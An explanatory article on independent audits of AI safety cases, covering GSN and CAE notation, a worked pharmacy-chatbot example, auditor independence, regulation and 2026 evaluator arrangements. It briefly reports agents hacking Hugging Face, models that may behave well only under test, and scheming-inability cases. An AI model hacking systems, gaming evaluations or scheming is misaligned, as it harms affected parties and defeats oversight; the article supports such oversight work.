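# Independent Audit of AI Safety and Assurance Cases

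## What a safety case is and what an independent audit of it examines

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun writing them since 2024. A safety case is one type of assurance case, a document that can make the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or fairness. In an independent audit, someone who had no part in writing the case examines it against stated criteria.

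Unlike a file of test results, a safety case includes an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that the case must be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough, and that the author of the case must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The author of the case bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

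### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Other industries adopted them after their own disasters. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018). The railways followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*).

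Safety cases reflect a change in how British regulators wrote rules. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, contrasts two old factory laws. The power press regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 told employers to fence dangerous machinery securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases extend the fencing rule's approach. The regulator sets a goal, the operator decides how to meet it and writes down why that is enough, and the regulator challenges the reasoning.

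The same flexibility appealed to people working on AI, where methods change quickly and differ between companies. In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, a paper by Clymer and colleagues, proposed four kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. That August, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, AISI (now the AI Security Institute), announced research on sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Between December 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Safety Cases* page, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks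 dangerous cyber abilities, sketches of two other kinds of argument, and a worked example on safeguards against misuse.

AI developers have adopted only part of the safety case practice used in established industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers in those industries start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. Frontier AI cases mostly concern a finished model just before release, and argue from tests of that model. The paper compares this with aerospace, where a system is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test planes did not crash is only one part of the argument. An auditor of a case begun at the end of development is therefore likely to find plenty of test results but few records of why anyone chose the design.

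### The parts of a case

In an invented case, the pharmacy example, a hospital wants to give its ward nurses a chatbot that answers questions on drug doses. The developer writes a safety case whose top claim is that the chatbot's dosing errors pose a tolerable risk at that one hospital. Five lower claims support it, and the developer attaches one artefact to each. An artefact is a document, log, configuration or similar item that serves as evidence.

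| Claim | Artefact | Why the artefact would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The developer has identified all hazards | A hazard log | Whoever compiled the log looked everywhere a dosing error could start |
| C2: Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous | A report of 3,000 test questions with no dangerous answer | The questions resemble those that nurses ask, and the graders can recognise a dangerous answer |
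| C3: Every answer passes a dose-range filter | The filter's configuration | The live system uses this configuration, and no answer can reach a nurse by another route |
| C4: Nurses check answers before acting | A staff policy that tells them to | Nurses on a busy ward do what the policy tells them |
| C5: The deployed version is the tested one | A hash of the software build | The hospital's copy gives the same hash |

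(A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the string, so two copies with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same software.)

The consultancy Adelard developed one of the two common notations for safety cases. Its guide, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. For example, "Unit testing is complete" is a claim, but a commitment to patient safety is not. Evidence is whatever the author cites to show that a claim is true.

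The right-hand column of the table holds the warrants. A warrant is the reason why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim, or why lower claims support a higher one. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Macmillan's textbook page *Identifying elements of an argument* explains warrants as the assumptions under an argument, whether or not the writer states them. Unstated warrants cause most of the problems. Part of the warrant for C2 is arithmetic. If 1 answer in 1,000 were dangerous, 3,000 independent questions would produce no dangerous answer only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05), so a clean run is decent evidence of a lower rate. The rest is an assumption, which arithmetic can't check, that the test questions are like the ones nurses will type on a night shift.

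Context defines the conditions under which a claim holds. In the pharmacy example, it includes the hospital, its nurses, its drug list, and what the developer means by "dangerous" and "tolerable". If the chatbot were moved to a children's hospital, the evidence might no longer support the claims, even if their wording stayed the same.

Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal in GSN. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it, and a circle holds a solution, a reference to an item of evidence. Context has its own symbol, and ovals hold assumptions (marked A) and justifications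 (marked J). Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and lines with hollow ones mean "in the context of". Loops aren't allowed, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly. A diagram of the pharmacy example would have the top claim in a rectangle at the top, a strategy such as "argue over each way a wrong dose could reach a patient" beneath it, then five rectangles, each leading to a circle.

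Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, serves the same purpose as GSN using three kinds of node. Claims and evidence correspond to GSN's goals and solutions, and an argument node describes the approach that links them, for instance "argue by considering safety of subsystems".

Both notations let an author leave out the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. A GSN goal can connect straight to a solution, and Adelard treats the argument node as optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Leaving it out seems fine for a wiring standard but is harder to defend in frontier AI, where researchers still disagree about what the tests show. Feakins and colleagues object to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. An auditor who meets such a gap has to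 write out the missing warrant before testing it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club itself warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

### Four jobs that go by similar names

An "audit" of an AI system can mean several things, which are easy to confuse.

Testing a model means measuring what it does. A tester might write 500 new dosing questions, put them to the chatbot and have pharmacists grade the answers. The error rate can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the tester doesn't have to judge whether it is low enough for the ward or consider what nurses do with a wrong answer.

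Checking that a company follows its own policy mostly means checking records. If the developer has promised a 3,000-question test before every release, the checker looks for the test report and compares its date with the release date. But a company can comply fully with a bad policy, as Buhl and colleagues point out about safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers say which capabilities would call for which safeguards. A safety case can draw on the framework, but its author must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

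Certifying against a standard means comparing a product, or the process that produced it, with requirements that other people set in advance. A certifier might confirm that the chatbot's developer keeps a hazard log in the required format and reviews it every quarter. Certification works well where the standard's writers could foresee the hazards, but these checks don't establish whether the log is complete for this chatbot in this hospital.

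Auditing a safety case means testing the developer's argument. The auditor may run tests, read policies and consult standards, all to find out whether the top claim has the support that the developer says it has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. Its frontier AI audit combines the two across a whole company's safety and security practices, with deep access to non-public information. The audit of a single safety case is narrower, and an outsider can attempt one from published documents alone, though with less evidence.

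### What the auditor asks

An audit of a safety case examines whether its conclusion follows, whether its evidence is what the author says it is, and what is missing.

To answer the first question, the auditor assumes every lower claim is true and asks whether the top claim could still be false. In the pharmacy example it could, because C2 only puts the rate of dangerous answers below 1 in 1,000. If the nurses ask 400 questions a day, there could be nearly three dangerous answers a week even if C2 is true. The dose-range filter will stop a tenfold overdose, but it will pass a dose that is normal for most adults and wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. For patients like that, the case depends heavily on C4. The auditor can work all of this out without opening any artefacts.

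To check that the evidence is what the author says it is, an auditor has to examine the artefacts and often the systems and events they describe. The checks include whether the tester put the 3,000 questions to this build, whether the filter was on at the time, and whether the configuration file matches the one on the live server. Wilkinson, writing about industrial sites, says it is not unusual for the reality on an installation to differ from the safety case. Some well-managed installations submit poor cases, and some poor installations submit cases that make conditions look better than they are, so a well-written case is only weak evidence that a site is well run.

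The hardest part of an audit is finding what the safety case omits, because there is no text to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause severe harm and compare the result with the developer's analysis. Doing their own analysis first keeps the developer's from influencing it. An auditor who did this for the chatbot might notice that no claim covers a change to the hospital's drug list, or a mid-shift outage after nurses have stopped looking doses up elsewhere. Such a search is never complete, so the auditor can only report where they looked.

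Whoever wrote the safety case is badly placed to do any of this. Someone who left a hazard out of the log because it never occurred to them is unlikely to find it by rereading the log, and someone who made an assumption without noticing will probably miss it again. Barrett and colleagues identify confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as problems with developers' own cases. To counter the bias, they followed a suggestion from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. Someone whose job is to get the system approved would find it hard to do that with much conviction.

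Incentives may be the worse problem in AI. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability and speed while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. They also describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. They add groupthink, in which close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, and all of these problems can arise without anyone being dishonest.

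Authors have one large advantage in that they know the system. Wilkinson argues that an operator will always know an installation better than any regulator, and that most of the benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. Sujan and colleagues report that Lord Cullen likewise thought a safety case should assure the operators themselves first and satisfy regulatory requirements second. Handing the writing to outsiders risks losing that benefit, and a speech on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales (2017) lists outsourcing the safety case among the things that went wrong with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. The older industries settled on having the operator write the case and an independent regulator, often with legal power to stop the activity, challenge it.

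An outside challenger starts out knowing much less than the author, and catching up takes a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months on one case published by Google DeepMind. Part of that time went into building a model of the system and working out how it could cause harm. Google DeepMind may already have done this work but had not published it with the case.

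## Setting up the audit: rules, independence and access

An outside auditor starts out knowing less than the author of a safety case, and how much of that gap the auditor can close depends largely on terms the two sides agree before the auditor reads anything. If the contract gives no right to see raw test logs, the auditor has to take the developer's word for what happened in the tests. Readers of the verdict need to know the terms too, because a clean result is much weaker evidence if the auditor saw only a summary instead of the logs.

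### What to settle before reading the case

A safety case supports a decision, and the auditor needs to know which one. In the pharmacy example, the hospital has to decide whether to switch the chatbot on for its ward nurses. If the chatbot were already running and the hospital were deciding whether to keep it, the auditor could ask for records of real errors, and a "no" would take away a tool that nurses had come to rely on. For frontier models, the important decision may come well before public release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders, so an audit just before launch could come too late for some risks.

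The two sides also have to agree on what "the system" includes. For the chatbot, that means the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, the filter settings and the hospital's drug list. The hash that supports C5 may cover only some of these (the drug list could easily be in a separate database). Brundage and colleagues say that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want every finding to come with conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the chatbot, one condition would be that nobody has updated the model since the audit.

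The top claim is that dosing errors pose a "tolerable" risk, so the audit criteria have to define "tolerable" before the auditor sees any results. The hospital might decide that the chatbot should cause no more harm than the printed guide it replaces. If the developer picked the threshold after running the tests, it would be tempted to choose one that the results just meet.

The chatbot audit needs a pharmacist, a statistician, someone who knows how a ward works at night and someone who can read a configuration file. One person is unlikely to have all these skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says reviewers also need experience with structured safety arguments. A frontier model may behave well only when it appears to be under test, so its evaluators have to understand how that could distort the results.

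Whoever pays the auditor, the fee should be the same whatever the verdict, and the auditor should still receive it after stopping early for lack of evidence. The hospital could pay instead of the developer, since it relies on the case, but this helps less if the hospital's managers are also keen to launch.

The time an audit needs is easy to underestimate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes an investigation at OpenAI by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, after agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A contract can allow for such delays by starting the audit period when the artefacts arrive and letting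 the auditor extend it.

Access covers documents, logs, the running system and private conversations with staff. It also creates a risk for the developer, because thieves may target an auditor who holds confidential material. METR (2026) describes precautions that include limiting which programs its computers can run and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

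The last thing to settle is who controls publication. A developer can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but a right to approve the text would let it suppress a bad verdict. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used an arrangement between these two. METR sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and each could redact any non-public information about itself. METR marked a redaction explicitly only if it judged the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Even an unused right to withdraw is a concern, because it gives the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

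### Who must write a case, and who can reject it

In older industries, law or regulation sets many of the terms of an audit, so the checker doesn't have to negotiate them. A company needs a licence to run a British nuclear site, and the licence conditions require it to produce safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses them and can withhold permission or order a shutdown. British defence works similarly, except that the regulators are part of the ministry that buys and operates the equipment.

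Automated driving offers two models for auditing safety. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a self-audit and an independent assessment, but doesn't set a minimum level of driving safety. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. The manufacturer must document why the system is safe. An approval authority, or a technical service acting for the authority, then audits the documents and tests the car, and the authority can refuse approval. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a wider regulation on automated driving that explicitly requires a safety case.

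| Regime | What the developer or operator must produce | Who checks it | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | A safety case | The Office for Nuclear Regulation | Withhold permission, order a shutdown |
| UK defence | A safety case | Independent safety auditors and the ministry's own regulators | Regulators can restrict or stop an activity |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, if the company adopts the standard | An independent assessor | Decline to confirm that the case meets the standard |
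| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety documentation and a safety management system | An approval authority or its technical service | The authority can refuse approval |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A model report that justifies the remaining risk | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators testing the model in most cases | The European Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
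| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, transparency reports and risk assessments | No independent auditor | The Attorney General can seek penalties for missing or false documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | No independent auditor | The state can seek penalties |

The European regime comes closest of the three AI regimes to the older pattern. The AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. These evaluators test the model but do not have to judge the argument in the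 report. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to disclose safety information but does not require an independent audit of it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and send the state risk assessments covering their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report serious incidents, set up channels for whistleblowers and tell staff about their rights. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident or make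 materially false statements about compliance.

New York's RAISE Act also requires disclosure but no audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In September 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Auditors can also seek a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organization". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one of the laws' authors said industry can't be left to grade its own homework, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Developers may still want an audit, since it can help to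 reduce their legal liability for harm.

The registration law gives a usable test of independence, which an auditor could apply to any engagement:

- No financial, business, employment or other interest may exist that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity.
- Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- Nobody may work on the audit who held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

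California requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits under SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The state may extend independent audits to frontier models. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of the auditor laws and gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the options, which include requiring developers to have a verification organization work on site and to get outside verification of the documents they already file.

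Federal policy relies on companies' consent. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

### Levels of assurance and kinds of assessment

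Without a legal standard for access, a report can be called an audit whether the auditor read a summary or interviewed the staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
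|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited time with one system, and heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly what that system's properties are, if the company's information is accurate | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Whether risks across the company are under control, as well as those of one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
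| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and internal processes | The same, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

C2 in the pharmacy example is the claim that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the report of the 3,000 test questions, ask the chatbot some new ones and say whether the results agree. At AAL-2, the auditor could see the raw logs and talk to the people who ran the tests, and might find that the developer ran the test four times and reported only the clean run. The auditor would need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide, to rule out that someone had doctored the logs before handing them over.

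An audit's assurance level should limit how strongly the auditor words the verdict. At AAL-1, "the chatbot is safe enough for this ward" is too strong unless the auditor adds "if the developer's records are accurate". The condition matters because a developer with a stake in the verdict would be tempted to make its records look better.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into three kinds by the work the assessor does. Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review all the reasoning from results to conclusion. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. Someone who writes new test questions about dosing because the developer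 has no pharmacist is supplementing the safety case, and would be a poor choice to audit it because California has a rule against evaluating one's own earlier work.

Auditing a safety case falls mostly under confirmation, specifically what the Forum calls holistic review. The Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who does no hands-on testing is unlikely to find new ways around a safeguard. An auditor would therefore normally want some robustness testing too, at least for the claims the safety case depends on most.

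The two schemes cover different things, so an audit report could usefully state both. Rerunning a test is confirmation at any assurance level, but it proves more if the auditor chose which test to rerun. The larger disagreement is over who makes such choices. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors "where appropriate", and the developers decide when and in how much depth an assessment would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they want auditors to be free to change methods and scope in response to what they find.

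### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no detailed standard for what an auditor must test and doesn't specify who the auditors will be.

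On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

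Under the accord, an auditor checks whether controls work as intended, which is a different job from auditing a safety case. The auditor could confirm that a monitoring system flags everything its designers meant it to flag without ever examining an argument that flagging those things makes the model safe enough.

Anthropic has gone furthest in describing what an outsider will see. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, this is the top of three tiers:

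- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
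- The third tier, so far METR's alone, adds access like an employee's and keeps similar publication rights.

METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

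Excluding architecture could matter for some safety arguments. Suppose a developer argues that it would notice a scheming model because staff can read the model's reasoning. That argument holds only if the model does its important reasoning in words, which depends partly on its architecture. An auditor who can't see the architecture has to accept the developer's attestation that the model reasons this way, meaning a statement without an artefact that shows it is true.

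Anthropic cannot veto what METR says about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what was removed. This improves on the terms of METR's spring exercise, because readers can at least learn that the auditor objected. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Of the assurance levels, the arrangement looks closest to AAL-2. It gives METR a lot of non-public information, but METR still reads records that Anthropic's systems produced, and nobody has shown that METR could detect deliberate deception.

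OpenAI has published less detail. It had not yet presented a plan for embedding evaluators when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* appeared in October. OpenAI says the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings while the company protects sensitive information.

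In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

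Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The companies have reason to worry about leaks, since an embedded evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators from working at another company while embedded at the first. That would protect secrets but shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

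Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They want control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Objections to these arrangements

The most basic objection is that the company picks its auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, even if nobody mentions it. The Hugging Face investigation gives her some support, because concern about future access influenced the report without OpenAI needing to threaten anyone. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

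One reply is that a chosen evaluator can still report unfavorable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later. This is decent evidence against simple capture. But the review came out about three months after the report it examined, so it can't show what happens when a verdict would delay a valuable launch.

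A structural solution would take the choice away from management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects members of its board, can require an external review. This helps ensure that a review takes place, but the reviewer still needs the company's cooperation to see anything. Some critics think only state regulation is adequate, and compare private AI auditors to accountants with conflicts of interest. The nuclear regulator is the obvious model for them, since an operator can't replace it with a more lenient one.

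Others object that there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents, and calls the result of partial coverage "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell answered that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process.

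Krell is probably right about auditing a whole company. Auditing one safety case is a smaller job, because the auditor can use the case to decide what to check. If the top claim would hold without C1 but not without C4, an auditor with little time should spend it on C4. The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, which six people working full time could do in about three weeks. Auditors with internal access have much more to read, however, and new risk reports keep coming out. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November. Six people may be enough to check a report's main claims, but so far not quickly enough for a decision due the same month.

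The remaining objection concerns money and social ties. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by frontier AI companies' employees. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies, which it discloses. In September a Substack author, Kevin Bass, alleged that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the allegation and said that it had not evaluated whether it was true. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, replied that the organisation had not received the shares. A commenter pointed out that a co-founder of Coefficient Giving is married to the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

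Trump administration officials, by contrast, have suspected evaluators of being too hostile to AI. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, and *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that these ties had nearly ruled out third-party evaluators for the administration. The same small community is also accused of being too close to Anthropic. Both charges could be true of different people, and neither establishes whether a particular finding is wrong.

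Commercial ties are easier to check. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. Faculty may be able to show that it meets this requirement, perhaps because it works separately from the rest of Accenture. But an auditor with such ties should explain in its report why it is still independent, and state the sums involved, before judging safeguards that the money helped pay for.

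## Testing whether the argument supports its conclusion

The usual procedure for testing a safety case's argument comes from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) sets it out in four stages. The auditor works out what the argument is, checks that it is well formed, checks that it is complete enough to judge, and only then criticises it. Later stages take more effort and more knowledge of the subject. The order matters because an argument can look weak when its author has only failed to explain a term. An auditor who finds a serious problem at one stage should usually send the case back before starting the next.

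### Finding the argument

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges*. Reviewers call extracting the argument from such a file "industrial archaeology".

If the developer of the pharmacy chatbot delivers forty pages of prose instead of a list of five claims, the auditor writes out each claim as a sentence that is either true or false, notes what supports it, and asks the developer to confirm the result. Without that confirmation, the developer can answer any later criticism by saying the auditor misread the case.

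Claims can appear where a reader doesn't expect them, such as in a GSN strategy, which should only describe how the argument proceeds. Suppose the developer's strategy is "argue over two independent layers of protection, the filter and the nurses". This claims that the layers are independent, which nothing in C1 to C5 supports. The claim may well be false, since nurses who know that a filter screens every answer have less reason to check the answers themselves. The auditor should remove the claim from the strategy and list it with the others.

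### Checking the form

The auditor next checks only the structure of the argument. The usual faults are unsupported claims, evidence that is not tied to a particular claim, parts of the argument that do not connect to the rest, and circular reasoning.

Circular reasoning can be hard to spot. Suppose the graders in the 3,000-question test counted an answer as dangerous only if it matched a hazard in the developer's log, and the developer defends C1, the claim that it identified all hazards, by pointing out that the test revealed no new ones. C1 and C2 then depend on each other. If a hazard were missing from the log, the graders would overlook it, and the developer would cite their clean result as proof that the log was complete. GSN forbids loops, but a diagram of this case might show no loop because nobody drew the link created by the grading instructions.

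### Checking that the case is complete enough to judge

Undefined terms are the most common obstacle here. C2 is the claim that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is "dangerous", but a dose 20% too high might matter little for paracetamol and a great deal for a drug with a narrow safety margin, such as digoxin. "Answer" needs a definition too. If the chatbot declined 1,000 of the 3,000 test questions, the test produced only 2,000 answers. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of giving none in 2,000 answers, compared with 5% in 3,000.

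The auditor also looks for missing warrants, which the GSN standard calls "leaps of faith". In the standard's example, the author claims that a factory press is acceptably safe and supports this only by saying that a safety cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. A reader can't see how the cage supports the claim without the missing steps: the argument deals with each operating hazard in turn, one hazard is that the machinery could trap an operator's hands, and the cage deals with that hazard.

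The pharmacy example has a similar gap between C3, the dose-range filter, and the top claim. The missing step is something like "the dosing errors that harm patients are mostly doses outside the normal range". Once that is written down, a pharmacist can object that the filter would pass a normal dose of the wrong drug, or a normal dose given twice as often as it should be. The auditor should write the most reasonable version of the missing step, since attacking a silly one would waste everyone's time, and ask the developer whether that is the step they intended.

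### Criticising the argument

Almost all safety arguments are inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. The auditor therefore has to decide whether the premises make it probable enough. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists six attributes to consider, and each corresponds to a fault that an auditor might find in the pharmacy example.

| Attribute | Possible fault in the pharmacy example |
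|---|---|
| Coverage | The 3,000 questions deal with only 60 of the 200 drugs that the ward uses |
| Dependency | The filter and the test graders rely on the same table of doses, so an error in the table would get past both |
| Definition | The developer limits the top claim to nurses "who follow the policy", which leaves out the riskiest situations |
| Directness | The staff policy shows what managers asked for, which is only indirect evidence of what nurses do |
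| Relevance | The developer ran the test on an earlier version of the chatbot |
| Robustness | A single dangerous answer among the 3,000 would badly weaken the support for C2 |

If a pharmacist reclassified just one answer as dangerous, the test would no longer be good evidence that the rate is below the limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. A chatbot right at that limit would produce one or none in 3,000 about 20% of the time. But a narrow margin isn't always a weakness, since a deliberately pessimistic calculation that only just passes can be more persuasive than an optimistic one that passes easily.

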